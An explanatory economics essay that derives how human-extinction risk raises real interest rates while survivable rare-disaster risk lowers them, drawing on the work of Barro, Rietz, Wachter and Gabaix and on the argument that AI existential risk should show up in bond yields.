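# Human extinction risk and rare-disaster risk: their opposite effects on real interest rates

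## How beliefs about the future enter a real interest rate

The real interest rate is the return on lending after inflation. Lenders give up spending now to spend later, so the return they ask for depends partly on whether they expect to be richer by then, how sure they are of it, and whether they expect to be alive to spend the money. Economists have therefore begun to look in bond yields for signs of what investors believe about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which some researchers expect to multiply economic growth and others fear could end in catastrophe.

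Fear of catastrophe is the harder of the two beliefs to detect in bond yields because it can move real interest rates in either direction. Suppose people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year. If they expect most people to survive but be much poorer, they want savings for the bad years, so they bid up the price of safe bonds and real rates fall. If they expect the catastrophe to kill everyone, savings would be useless afterward, so they save less and borrowers have to offer higher rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue for the second effect. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, also accept it, but distinguish it from the first effect, which operates in older work on rare disasters.

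### Bonds, yields and inflation

The simplest bond is a zero-coupon bond, which makes a single payment on a set date. Suppose such a bond pays 100 in ten years and sells today for 74.41. The buyer's money grows by 3% a year, since 74.41 × 1.03¹⁰ = 100, and this growth rate is the bond's yield. More generally, a bond that costs V today and pays one unit in h years has a yield of V^(−1/h) − 1. A higher price means a lower yield. If the ten-year bond yielded 4%, it would cost only 67.56.

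Most government bonds promise sums of money that don't adjust for inflation, so their yields are nominal. A saver who earns 5% while prices rise by 2% can buy about 3% more at the end of the year, but if prices rise by 6%, the saver can buy less than before. Inflation-linked bonds, such as the American Treasury Inflation-Protected Security (TIPS), remove this risk. The Treasury raises the principal of a TIPS in line with consumer prices and pays a fixed percentage of that adjusted principal every six months (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). If prices rise by 20% over the life of the bond, a principal of $1,000 becomes $1,200, and the interest payments grow in proportion. The yield on a TIPS is therefore a real yield, and the gap between it and the yield on an ordinary Treasury bond of the same length is roughly the inflation that investors expect.

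The real yield is the relevant one because a saver gives up goods now to have goods later, and beliefs about growth or disaster affect how much those later goods are worth. A researcher can estimate a real rate by subtracting expected inflation from a nominal rate, but nobody observes expected inflation directly. Chow and colleagues give an example from September 2023, when a simple statistical forecast that extended past inflation would have predicted 3.7% inflation for the coming year, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. Using one forecast instead of the other changes the estimated real rate by a full percentage point, which would obscure most of the effects at issue.

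Chow and colleagues also mention three distortions in TIPS yields, which they judge to be fairly small: TIPS are harder to trade than ordinary Treasuries, investors want some compensation for not knowing where real rates will go, and the Treasury never repays less than the original principal, even after deflation, which makes the bond slightly more valuable than a pure inflation-linked promise. The "10-year" yield in U.S. Treasury's *Daily Treasury Rates* (2026) comes from a curve that the Treasury fits to market prices each day, rather than from a particular bond. It describes a bond with regular interest payments, so researchers who want zero-coupon yields have to calculate them from such curves.

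### One saver's choice

Suppose a person consumes C₀ this year and will consume an uncertain amount C₁ next year. Let u(C) be the wellbeing they get from a year's consumption, and let u′(C) be marginal utility, the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. Marginal utility falls as consumption rises, since an extra meal matters more to a hungry person than to a full one. The person may also care less about next year's wellbeing just because it comes later. If ρ is the rate of this pure time preference, a unit of next year's wellbeing counts today as e^(−ρ), or about 0.99 when ρ is 1%.

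Now let the saver give up one small unit of consumption and lend it safely. The cost is u′(C₀). Next year 1 + r units come back, each worth u′(C₁), so the expected gain, judged from today, is e^(−ρ)(1 + r)E[u′(C₁)], where E denotes the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. If the gain were larger than the cost, the saver would lend more, and if it were smaller, less. The saver is content only when

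u′(C₀) = (1 + r) · E[e^(−ρ) u′(C₁)].

This is the Euler equation. For one person who faces a given interest rate, it determines how much to save. In a whole economy that produces and consumes a roughly fixed amount each year, people cannot all save more at once, so the equation determines the interest rate, r, instead. When news makes everybody want to save more, r falls until people are again willing to consume what the economy produces.

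### The stochastic discount factor

Dividing both sides by u′(C₀) and by 1 + r gives

1/(1 + r) = E[e^(−ρ) u′(C₁)/u′(C₀)].

The left side is the price today of a safe bond that pays one unit of consumption next year. The expression in brackets is the stochastic discount factor (SDF), the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state of the world. It is called stochastic because it varies across states. It is high in states where people are poor and an extra unit would help a lot, and low in states where they are rich. The price of the safe bond is the average of these values, or the expected SDF.

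Cochrane's *Asset Pricing* builds the standard textbook treatment on the same saver's choice, and the result extends to any asset. The asset's price is the average, across states, of its payoff multiplied by the SDF. A safe bond pays the same in every state, so only the SDF can move its price. A share price can rise because investors value future consumption more highly or because they expect larger profits, which is the reason Andrews and Farboodi give for studying government bonds instead of AI stocks. For a bond that matures in ten years, the SDF is the product of ten yearly ones, so its yield reflects beliefs about the whole decade.

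### Power utility and the three-term formula

To get numbers, economists usually assume power utility, in which marginal utility is u′(C) = C^(−γ). The exponent γ is risk aversion, which measures how fast the value of an extra unit falls as consumption rises. With γ = 2, someone whose consumption halves values an extra unit four times as much as before, and with γ = 4, sixteen times as much. The SDF becomes e^(−ρ)(C₁/C₀)^(−γ).

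Uncertainty about future consumption can lower the real interest rate. Suppose ρ is zero, γ is 2, and next year's consumption is equally likely to be 10% higher or 10% lower than this year's. The SDF is 1.1⁻² = 0.826 in the good state and 0.9⁻² = 1.235 in the bad one. The average is 1.031, so people will pay 1.031 units today for a certain unit next year, and the real interest rate is about −3%. If they were certain that consumption would not change, the price would be 1 and the rate zero. Average consumption is the same in both cases, but risk raises the bond's price because the bad state raises the value of savings by more than the good state lowers it. Economists call the extra saving that people attempt for this reason precautionary saving.

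The general formula takes one more assumption, that the growth of log consumption, ln(C₁/C₀), follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with average g and standard deviation σ. The logarithm of the SDF is then −ρ − γ ln(C₁/C₀), which is also normal, with average −ρ − γg and variance γ²σ². The expected value of the exponential of a normal variable is the exponential of its average plus half its variance, so the bond price is

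E[SDF] = exp(−ρ − γg + ½γ²σ²).

Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives the interest rate, in continuously compounded form:

**r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ².**

With ρ = 1%, γ = 2, g = 1.5% and σ = 2%, the safe rate is 1% + 3% − 0.08% = 3.92%.

The first term, ρ, is impatience. An extinction hazard acts much as ρ does, by making later consumption count for less. The second term reflects that people who expect to be richer see less need to save, so it takes a higher interest rate to make them wait. With γ = 1 and ρ = 1%, Chow and colleagues get a real rate of 2% when growth is 1% a year, and 31% when growth is 30%, their threshold for an AI-driven growth explosion. Expecting rapid growth from AI therefore raises yields, as fear of extinction does, and a rise in yields alone would not show which was the cause.

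The last term is precautionary saving, which is tiny in ordinary times. Doubling σ to 4% in the example lowers the rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point, and σ would have to exceed 7% to lower it by a full point. The term is small because it assumes that growth follows a bell curve, in which huge surprises almost never happen. With g = 1.5% and σ = 2%, a 30% fall in consumption within a year is more than eighteen standard deviations below the average. Raising σ slightly cannot account for the fear of such a fall, so a survivable disaster needs a separate term.

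The growth term depends most on the formula's assumptions, because it requires that an extra unit of consumption matter less to richer people. Chow and colleagues discuss exceptions. If people cared only about how their consumption compared with everyone else's, growth that raised everyone's consumption equally would give nobody a reason to save less. A steady arrival of new goods could also keep extra spending valuable however rich people became. In either case, the prospect of a boom would not change the real rate, but the prospect of extinction would still raise it. Uninsurable personal risks, such as losing a job, also lower the rate, but in the simplest models that include them, the rate's response to growth stays the same.

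Notation varies between papers in ways that can mislead. Under power utility, γ measures both dislike of risk and reluctance to shift consumption between years. Its inverse, 1/γ, is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which some papers call σ. Chow and colleagues do this, so they write 1/σ where the formula above has γ, and they write the variance of growth as "Var". They also call their δ the probability of death, although it enters their equation as the probability of survival. In the formula above, g is the average growth of the logarithm of consumption. If a paper uses the growth rate of average consumption instead, the last term becomes ½γ(γ + 1)σ².

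### Extinction and survivable disaster

Extinction means that no humans are left, so no asset has an owner. Its yearly probability is the extinction hazard, π. A survivable disaster is a rare, sudden fall in consumption after which most people are still alive and markets still exist. It happens with yearly probability p and destroys a share b of consumption.

Treating extinction as a survivable disaster with b equal to one gives the wrong sign. As consumption approaches zero, C^(−γ) grows without limit, so a bond that paid out in a world of zero consumption would be infinitely valuable. That would apply to a starving survivor, but extinction leaves nobody to value consumption. Andrews and Farboodi therefore set the SDF in that state to zero, presuming that living investors place no value on payments that arrive after humanity has gone. (They note that the SDF could also be zero in an economy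 so abundant that nobody wants for anything.) *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents mostly wrote, runs into the same difficulty because its model sets consumption after extinction to zero. In the preface, which he wrote himself, Chen counts this among the agents' minor mathematical errors and says that consumption in extinction is better left undefined.

Extinction also differs from an individual's death because a bondholder who dies leaves the bond to somebody. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows that people who care about their descendants can at least partly offset the risk of their own death by having children, but that no such hedge exists against extinction. A purely selfish person would treat the two risks the same.

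Some of the catastrophes that people fear from AI are hard to classify as either extinction or a survivable disaster. Growiec and Prettner point out that "existential risk", as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term, also includes a future in which an AI takes control and leaves humans alive but permanently powerless. Whether bondholders in that future resemble the survivors of a depression depends on whether anyone still honours their bonds. A survivable disaster can also happen while the economy as a whole grows. In Chen's main example, AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. This household is the one that buys the bonds, and with Chen's risk aversion of 4, an extra unit of consumption becomes about three times as valuable to it.

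### How small the signal is

Real yields also respond to government borrowing, central banks, and changes in the term premium, the extra return investors want for committing their money for many years. Population ageing affects yields more slowly. According to *What Next for r\*?* (Rachel, 2025), ageing and slower growth played important roles in the fall of about five percentage points in advanced economies' underlying safe rate since 1970.

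The Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026) lists the 10-year TIPS yield at 2.91% and the 30-year yield at 3.28% on 2 December 2026. The 10-year yield had risen by 0.13 percentage points in two trading days, which is more than the roughly 0.1 points that an extinction hazard of one in a thousand a year would add.

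## Disasters with survivors: why they lower the safe rate

Economists first put rare disasters into their models to explain why shares had returned so much more than safe debt. In 1985 Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott reported that American shares had returned 6.98% a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978, while short-term debt that they treated as safe had returned only 0.80%. The gap of 6.18 percentage points is the equity premium, the extra return that shareholders receive for bearing risk. Economists would expect some premium, because shares do badly in recessions, when people most need money. But when Mehra and Prescott fitted a standard model to fluctuations in American consumption, the largest premium it could produce with a believable safe rate was about 0.35 percentage points.

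*Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Barro, 2006) shows that the standard model gives a safe rate that is far too high and a premium on shares that is far too small. With ρ = 3%, γ = 4, g = 2.5% and σ = 2%, the three-term formula gives a safe rate of 12.7%, and shares earn only 0.16 points more. Ordinary ups and downs alone would produce a premium of 7 points only if γ were about 175, whereas finance economists usually put it between 2 and 5.

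Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, added a crash to the model. In one of his examples, output halves in a single year about once in 330 years. With γ = 5.3, the model then gives a safe rate of 0.89% and a premium of 6.15 points, both close to the historical figures. If a crash cuts output by only a quarter, crashes have to be more frequent and people more averse to risk to get similar results. A yearly chance of 1.4% and a γ of 8.85 give a safe rate of 0.84% and a premium of 6.49 points. Adding a crash lowers the safe rate and raises the premium because people who fear a crash want fewer shares and more safe debt. On this view, shares earned high returns for a century because shareholders were being compensated for a risk that mostly did not materialise.

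### The disaster term

Suppose that a disaster may strike next year with probability p. If it does not, consumption grows as it did in the three-term formula. If it does, people lose a further share b of their consumption, which multiplies C₁/C₀ by 1 − b. The SDF is e^(−ρ)(C₁/C₀)^(−γ), so the disaster multiplies it by (1 − b)^(−γ). If disasters strike independently of the ordinary ups and downs, the two parts separate, and the price of a safe bond is

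E[SDF] = exp(−ρ − γg + ½γ²σ²) × [(1 − p) + p·E[(1 − b)^(−γ)]].

The last bracket is the same as 1 + p(E[(1 − b)^(−γ)] − 1). To get the interest rate, take the logarithm of the price and change the sign. The logarithm of 1 + x is close to x when x is small, and the match becomes exact if the length of a period shrinks toward zero, as in Barro's model. The result is

**r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ² − p(E[(1 − b)^(−γ)] − 1).**

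Gabaix (2012) uses the same disaster term in *Variable Rare Disasters*, but writes it with the share of consumption people keep instead of the share they lose. The term (1 − b)^(−γ) is the value of an extra unit of consumption after the disaster, divided by its value without the disaster. Subtracting one gives the proportional increase.

If every disaster destroys 30% of consumption, an extra unit of consumption becomes 1.43 times as valuable at γ = 1, 2.04 times at γ = 2 and 4.16 times at γ = 4. Each percentage point of the yearly disaster probability p therefore lowers the safe rate by 0.43, 1.04 or 3.16 points. At γ = 2, a 1% yearly chance of losing 30% of consumption lowers the rate by about one point, as much as ordinary volatility of just over 7% a year did in the previous section's example.

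Part of this fall comes from lower average growth, not from risk itself. A 1% chance of losing 30% lowers average growth by 0.3 points, and a certain slowdown of that size would lower the rate by 0.3γ, or 1.2 points at γ = 4. The other two points come from precautionary saving.

For a given average disaster size, a wider spread of possible sizes lowers the safe rate more. At γ = 4, a disaster of 15% lowers the rate by 0.92 points for each point of p, and one of 45% lowers it by 9.93. If the two are equally likely, the average disaster is 30% and the rate falls by 5.4 points for each point of p, compared with 3.16 if every disaster is 30%.

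If the payoff on shares falls by the same fraction b as consumption in a disaster, shareholders lose money when it is worth the most to them. They therefore require an extra expected return of p·E[b((1 − b)^(−γ) − 1)] on top of the usual γσ². With b = 0.3 and γ = 4, this adds 0.95 percentage points to the equity premium for each percentage point of p. Expected returns on shares still fall when p rises, but by less than the safe rate.

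### Barro's calibration

Rietz was free to choose the crash, which is the obvious worry about his solution. Barro instead took p and b from history. Across 35 countries in the twentieth century, he counted sixty falls in output per person of at least 15%, which makes p 1.7% a year. The falls ranged from 15% to 64% and averaged 29%. He also allowed for governments that do not fully repay their debts in a disaster, as discussed below. The table gives the results, with ρ, g and σ as before. In the last row, companies' debt is half their equity, which makes shares riskier and multiplies the premium by 1.5.

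| | No disasters, γ = 4 | p = 1.7%, γ = 4 | p = 1.7%, γ = 3 | p = 2.5%, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected real return on bills | 12.7% | 3.5% | 6.1% | −0.7% |
| Expected real return on shares | 12.8% | 7.1% | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Equity premium (points) | 0.16 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Equity premium with company debt (points) | 0.24 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 7.8 |

In the seven large rich economies that Barro uses for comparison, bills returned 1.7% a year after inflation between 1954 and 2004, and shares earned about 7 points more. His main case, in the second column, comes much closer to these figures than the model without disasters, although its bill rate is still too high. But the fit is very sensitive to the parameters: reducing γ from 4 to 3 removes more than half of the premium, and raising p by less than a percentage point makes the return on bills negative.

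The size of this effect also depends on very few episodes. Ten of the sixty falls in Barro's list were 45% or more, all around World War II, and at γ = 4 they account for nearly three-quarters of the disaster term for a fully safe bond. Each percentage point of p lowers the safe rate by about 6.7 points with the listed sizes, but would lower it by 2.9 points if every disaster were of the average size.

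A country's luck in escaping disaster during the years with data matters much less. In Barro's main case, leaving out disaster years raises the measured premium by only about 0.4 percentage points. Most of the premium comes from people's fear of disaster, which persists in quiet years.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on an essay by Carmen and Vincent Reinhart, raises a different difficulty. Safe assets have a price in Barro's model, but nobody holds any, because everybody is alike and nobody wants to borrow. In the real world they exist in enormous quantities. This is a fair criticism of using the model to explain how much safe debt there is. It matters less for the interest rate, because the saver's condition from the previous section holds for anyone who can buy slightly more or less of the bond. The model does require that the people who set the price expect to lose about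 as much in a disaster as the average person.

### When the bond does not pay in full

The analysis so far assumes that the bond pays survivors in full. If it pays only a share R of its promised real payment, its payoff in the disaster is worth R(1 − b)^(−γ), and the disaster term becomes −p(E[R(1 − b)^(−γ)] − 1). With b = 0.3 and γ = 4, as before, each percentage point of p lowers the yield by 3.16 percentage points if the bond pays in full, but by only 1.92 if it pays 70% of the promised amount. Savers still value the bond as protection against disaster, but they value it less because it pays less when they need it.

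Barro had a reason to include this. In the Great Depression, government bills earned 7.5% a year in real terms while shares lost 15.3%, so bills were the refuge that the theory requires. In the world wars, holders of bills lost about as much as shareholders. Governments seldom refused outright to pay. Usually they let inflation destroy the value of what they owed. Barro judged that 25 of his sixty disasters involved such partial default, so he assumed that a disaster brings default with a probability q of 0.4, and that bondholders then lose the same share b as everyone else. The disaster term in the bill's promised yield is then

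−p[(1 − q)E[(1 − b)^(−γ)] + qE[(1 − b)^(1−γ)] − 1].

The exponent in the second average is 1 − γ because the payment shrinks by the factor 1 − b. Barro's risky bills have an expected return of 3.5%. Without default, his other assumptions imply a safe rate of about 1.3%, so the risk of default in a disaster raises the return by more than two percentage points. If the chance of default in a disaster is 0.3 instead of 0.4, the expected return on bills falls to 2.9%.

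A change in how much people trust the government can therefore look like a change in their fear of disaster. Miller, Paron and Wachter (2025), in *Sovereign default and the decline in interest rates*, use this to reinterpret the long fall in American yields. An earlier explanation was that disaster risk had risen. In their version of it, the yearly probability of disaster, p, has to rise from 2.1% in 1984–2000 to 4.8% in 2001–2021. They doubt this because greater fear of disaster should also have raised the VIX, an index of the stock market swings that option prices imply, and the average VIX was about the same in both periods. They get the same fall in yields with p fixed at 2.1% if bondholders expected to lose 16.5% of their money in a disaster during the first period and to gain 6% during the second. British data fit this account. In the 1980s and 1990s, ordinary British government bonds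 earned over 1.5 percentage points a year more than inflation-linked ones, which suggests that investors wanted compensation for inflation risk. The difference vanished after 2000.

Inflation-linked bonds such as TIPS protect savers if a government inflates away its debt, but the government could also fail to pay on them. Miller and colleagues note that TIPS yields rose with ordinary yields after 2021, and suggest that investors may have begun to fear losses on all government debt. If so, even TIPS yields can rise because of a disaster that people expect to survive.

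### Patience, passing fears and recovery

Power utility makes the safe rate respond very strongly to disaster risk. Gabaix points out that when the disaster probability p rises, the rate falls so far that the prices of risky assets tend to go up. This is odd, because it implies that news of a coming depression would tend to make shares more expensive. Share prices also rise in Barro's results, where introducing disasters increases the price-earnings ratio from 9.7 to 19.6.

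This happens because power utility fixes the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS) at 1/γ, where γ is risk aversion. Recursive preferences, which Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed in the late 1980s, let the EIS vary while γ stays fixed. The next table uses the general formula in Miller and colleagues, with γ at 4 and b at 0.3, and changes only the EIS.

| EIS | Fall in the safe rate per point of p (points) |
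|---|---|
| 0.25 (power utility) | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.89 |
| 1 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.93 |

The rate falls in every row, but the fall in the last row is less than a third of the fall in the first. People with a high EIS can accept a poorer future without saving much more for it, so most of the remaining fall comes from their wish to hold something that keeps its value in the disaster. Economists disagree about the EIS, so even if they know γ and b, they cannot confidently estimate p from a given fall in yields.

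Wachter (2008), in *Can Time-Varying Risk of Rare Disasters Explain Aggregate Stock Market Volatility?*, sets the EIS to one and lets p vary around an average of about 3.6% a year. Share prices then fall when p rises. The return on government bills moves little, partly because the preferences dampen the change and partly because a higher chance of disaster also means a higher chance of default. People want to save more, which lowers the return, but they also want compensation for the risk that the government won't repay them, which raises it.

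In Wachter's model p tends to drift back to its average, so a rise in p lowers short yields more than long ones. If p were constant, a higher p would lower yields at all maturities by the same amount, because every future year would look alike. Suppose a scare adds one point to p today and the addition halves every two years. The very short rate falls by the full amount in the first table row, 3.16 points, but over ten years the average addition to p is only about 0.28 points, so the ten-year yield falls by about 0.9 points. A fear about events in the 2030s would lower long yields and leave short rates unchanged.

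Gabaix holds p constant at 3.63% and varies how badly each kind of asset would do in a disaster. When investors become more pessimistic about what shares would be worth after a disaster, share prices fall but the real safe rate doesn't change, because people expect to lose the same amount of consumption as before. For ordinary government bonds, he varies how much inflation would jump in a disaster. Long bonds would lose more value from that jump than short ones, which helps explain why long yields are usually higher. His model gives a real short rate of 1.0%, compared with 16.6% without disasters, but he chose a ρ of 6.57% to produce the 1.0%, so that figure is not independent evidence for the model.

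All these models treat a disaster as a sudden and permanent loss, but real disasters last for years, and people often regain some of what they lost. Recovery matters most for long bonds. If consumption falls by 30% but half of the loss is recovered by the time the bond matures, the holder is only 15% poorer than without the disaster. At γ = 4, disaster risk then lowers the safe rate by 0.92 points instead of 3.16. For a one-year bond that pays at the bottom of the slump, recovery doesn't reduce the effect.

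Barro also considered how long disasters last. A country that shrinks by 35% over five years has missed five years of growth too, and counting that missed growth raises the average disaster size from 29% to 35%. That change alone would lower the expected return on bills from 3.5% to −2.0%. But when he also spread the disaster over three to five years, the return rose to between 0.8% and 2.0%.

### Mehra and Prescott's objection

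Mehra and Prescott disputed Rietz's solution in *The equity risk premium* (1988) and again in *The Equity Premium in Retrospect* (2003). They objected that, with a γ of 10, his model needs a 1-in-100 yearly chance that consumption drops by a quarter, and nothing like that had happened in the American data. They also argued that, if the model is right, the real interest rate should fall when people think disaster more likely and rise when the danger passes. Fear of another depression was probably high just after World War II and then faded, so real rates should have climbed as the war receded. The risk of nuclear war was low before 1945 and higher before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 than after it. Real rates, they say, did not move as these changes would imply.

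Barro's sixty disasters largely answer the first complaint. Falls in output of a quarter or more are rare in any one country but not in the world as a whole, and an American investor in 1930 or 1940 could not have known that the United States would be spared the worst of them. A calm sample can also give a misleading picture of growth. From 1954 to 2004, growth in the seven large economies roughly followed a bell curve. Over 1890–2004 it did not, and for Germany and Japan a standard measure of how often extreme years occur was more than ten times its value for a bell curve. Barro also needs a less extreme γ, about 4, where Rietz needed 9 or 10 with a 25% crash. However, Barro's data measure output, and consumption can fall by more or less than output.

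The complaint about timing is harder to answer. Barro cites low US real rates during World War II as a case where the prediction seems to hold. Wachter cites studies in which share prices fall during international political crises, and fall more in violent ones. This is evidence that investors care about disasters, but it is weak evidence about the safe rate, because shares could fall for many reasons. The later refinements weaken the prediction more than they confirm it. If the EIS is one or more, default is likely and the fear soon fades, even a sizeable rise in p might lower a ten-year yield by only a few tenths of a percentage point, which ordinary changes in inflation or government borrowing could easily hide.

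Nuclear war is also a poor test, for a reason that Mehra and Prescott do not discuss. Some people in 1962 may have feared a war with survivors, and others human extinction. If both fears were common, their opposite effects on the interest rate would have partly cancelled out, so we could infer little from an unremarkable rate about how frightened people were.

### When almost everything can be lost

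In another of Rietz's examples, about 98% of output disappears in a year, a crash he calls unprecedented but conceivable. If it happens once in ten thousand years, a risk aversion (γ) of only 1.59 is enough to produce a safe rate of 0.86% and a premium of 6.17 percentage points. In a model, very large losses can therefore produce a low safe rate and a high premium without the high risk aversion that smaller losses require, even at probabilities too low to check against any historical record.

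With relative risk aversion of γ = 4, losing 90% of consumption makes an extra unit 10,000 times as valuable. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of such a loss therefore lowers the safe rate by a full percentage point, if the bond still pays. For a loss of 99%, a chance of one in ten billion does the same. The disaster term stays finite only if extreme losses become unlikely faster than extra consumption becomes valuable. Each time the share of consumption that people keep falls tenfold, the chance of ending up that poor must shrink by a factor of more than 10^γ, or 10,000 here, and nobody has data that could settle whether it does.

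John Geweke showed in 2001 that a similar problem arises without any explicit disasters, and Martin Weitzman applied it to asset prices in 2007. The three-term formula assumes that people know σ, the volatility of growth. Suppose instead that they have to estimate it from a limited number of past years. Each possible value of σ contributes a factor of exp(½γ²σ²) to the bond price, and people average over all the possible values. Under the standard way of learning about a variance, the probability of a very high σ shrinks only as a power of σ, while the factor grows exponentially in σ². The average is therefore infinite, and the safe rate has no lower limit, for any positive γ and any finite number of years. In 2009 Weitzman extended the argument to catastrophic climate change.

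The usual way to keep the safe rate finite is to assume a floor below which consumption cannot fall. The rate then depends on where the floor is. Suppose that a disaster strikes on average once in 10,000 years, and that the chance of keeping less than a share x of consumption in it is x³, so the average loss is about 25%. With relative risk aversion of γ = 4 and a floor at 10% of present consumption, the disaster lowers the safe rate by 0.36 percentage points. With the floor at 1%, it lowers the rate by 3.96 points, although the two cases differ only in outcomes whose total probability is one in ten million a year. With the floor at zero, the rate falls without limit.

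## Human extinction: why it should raise the rate

The risk of human extinction raises the safe rate because an extra unit of consumption would be worth nothing to anyone if there were no survivors. The risk of a disaster that leaves survivors with almost nothing can instead push the safe rate down without limit.

### The extinction term

Suppose that humanity ends within the next year with probability π. If it survives, consumption grows as it did in the three-term formula, and the SDF is e^(−ρ)(C₁/C₀)^(−γ). If it does not, the SDF is zero. The price of a safe bond is the average over the two cases:

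E[SDF] = (1 − π) × exp(−ρ − γg + ½γ²σ²) + π × 0.

Taking logarithms and changing the sign turns the factor 1 − π into an extra term, −ln(1 − π), which is close to π when π is small (1.005% for a hazard of 1%). The interest rate is then

**r = ρ + π + γg − ½γ²σ².**

With ρ = 1%, γ = 2, g = 1.5% and σ = 2%, the rate was 3.92%. An extinction hazard of 1% a year raises it to 4.92%. Suppose a ten-year bond is safe in the sense that it pays as long as anyone is alive to collect, and that it sells for 74.41 and yields 3% when nobody fears extinction. With the 1% hazard, it would sell for about 67.30 and yield 4%.

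The new term contains neither γ nor b, so a one-percentage-point increase in π raises the rate by one percentage point, whatever people's risk aversion. Because extinction leaves no survivors, there is no one whose need for money could multiply the effect, as happens in a survivable disaster.

How bad people think extinction would be also makes no difference to the extra interest they require. Someone who regards it as the worst possible outcome requires the same extra interest as someone who regards it as no worse than their own death, since owning a bond improves the outcome for neither. The saver's condition depends on what one more unit of consumption is worth in each state, not on how bad the state is. This is less clear with recursive preferences. Chow and colleagues write in their 2023 draft that such preferences leave the effect of extinction risk unchanged, which is right if extinction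 enters as extra impatience. But if people treat extinction as one more risky outcome, they have to put a value on it, and that value affects how much they want money in the futures where they survive.

The timing of the extinction risk determines which yields move. Suppose the risk is zero for five years and 2% a year after that. The five-year yield does not change, and the ten-year yield rises by about one percentage point. The forward rate for years six to ten, the interest rate that today's bond prices imply for that period, rises by two points.

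### Shares and bonds lose together

Shares become worthless in extinction too. The price of any asset is the average of its payoff times the SDF across the futures in which people survive, multiplied by 1 − π. Extinction risk therefore raises the return investors require on every asset by π and leaves the gap between shares and bonds unchanged.

For this reason, Chow and colleagues separate the literature on rare disasters from their own subject. Extinction would make the return on both shares and bonds −100%, so it cannot help explain the equity premium. They class nuclear war as a rare disaster because even a full-scale war might leave many people alive.

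Extinction risk also lowers share prices, whereas in Barro's model the risk of a survivable disaster raised them. If the return that shareholders require exceeds the growth of dividends by five percentage points, shares sell for 20 times the coming year's dividends. Adding one point to the required return for extinction risk reduces that multiple to just under 17. Anyone who measures past returns lives in a world that survived, so compensation for extinction risk would appear in the data as a slightly higher return on every asset, with no bad years to explain it.

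### One person's death and everyone's

Economists first worked out this kind of discounting for individual deaths. Irving Fisher argued in 1930 that people who might not live to enjoy their savings prefer to consume earlier. Menahem Yaari gave the argument its modern form in 1965 with a model of a consumer who does not know how long they will live. Let d be a person's yearly chance of dying. If they have no heirs and can save only in ordinary bonds, this risk multiplies the weight they give next year's consumption by 1 − d, so d affects their saving decision just as π does above.

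Yaari also showed how insurance can remove the effect. Suppose 1,000 people each deposit 100 with an insurer, and anyone who dies during the year forfeits the deposit. The insurer lends the money at 2% and has 102,000 at the end of the year. If twenty depositors have died, the other 980 receive 104.08 each, a return of just over 4%. This contract is an annuity, and in general it pays survivors (1 + r)/(1 − d) per unit deposited. The saver's condition multiplies that return by the chance 1 − d of being alive to enjoy it, so d cancels. A person who can buy fair annuities therefore lets their spending grow at the same rate as someone who could not die.

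Olivier Blanchard applied this idea to a whole economy in a 1985 model where people face the same chance of death at every age and invest through annuities. In the basic version, the interest rate settles between ρ and ρ + d. It stays above ρ because new people keep entering the economy without savings, but individual mortality still raises the rate by less than one for one.

No insurer can do the same for extinction. Annuities work because some depositors die in any given year and others live to share what they leave. Extinction kills everyone at once, so no survivor is left to receive the forfeited deposits. Pooling more people doesn't help, so everyone's saving decision still depends on π.

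Heirs offer a second kind of protection, which also fails in extinction. Growiec and Prettner compare how people would discount the future if they cared only about themselves, about a whole family line, or about the survival of their genes. The table restates their results in the notation used here. It assumes a constant population, with births replacing deaths. α reflects the share of a parent's genes that a child carries, and the last row sets it to 0.5 for illustration.

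| What people care about | Yearly discount factor | Rise in discount rate per point of d | Rise in discount rate per point of π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own consumption | (1 − π)(1 − d) | 1 | 1 |
| A family line | 1 − π | 0 | 1 |
| Their genes | (1 − π)(1 − d)^(1 − α) | 0.5 | 1 |

If someone values their descendants' consumption as much as their own, their own death does not change the value of their savings, because a descendant will spend them. Only extinction counts in full in every row. Growiec and Prettner's model has no bond market, but if everybody's discount rate rises by π, the increase carries over directly into the saver's condition and so into r.

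Evidence from individuals may therefore mislead. A person who learns that they will die young may hardly change their saving if they have children to provide for, but this does not mean they would save as much if their children's lives were also threatened.

The best-known use of extinction risk as a discount rate is in the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government. Stern thought it wrong to value people less merely because they live later, but he accepted that future generations might never exist. He therefore set pure time preference at 0.1% a year to account for possible extinction. An annual risk of that size implies a nearly 10% chance of extinction within a century. Stern was choosing how a government ought to weigh the future and did not claim that investors used the same rate. If they did, it would add only 0.1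 percentage points to a bond yield.

### The argument about AI

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied the extinction term to AI in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argued that long-term real rates should rise with the prospect of either a boom from AI that serves human purposes or extinction by "unaligned" AI, which pursues goals of its own. At the end of 2022 the 30-year real rate in the United States was only 1.6%, so they concluded that investors did not expect either outcome soon, or else that the market was badly wrong.

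Economists dispute the claim that faster growth from AI would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year and the safe rate still falls to near zero. The argument about extinction is simpler because extinction would affect everyone equally, whereas the effect of growth depends partly on who receives the gains.

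The draft paper that followed the post adds extinction to the Euler equation as the derivation above does, by multiplying the value of next year's consumption by the chance of survival, 1 − π. The draft defines unaligned AI as technology that causes human extinction, so the argument does not cover an AI catastrophe with survivors.

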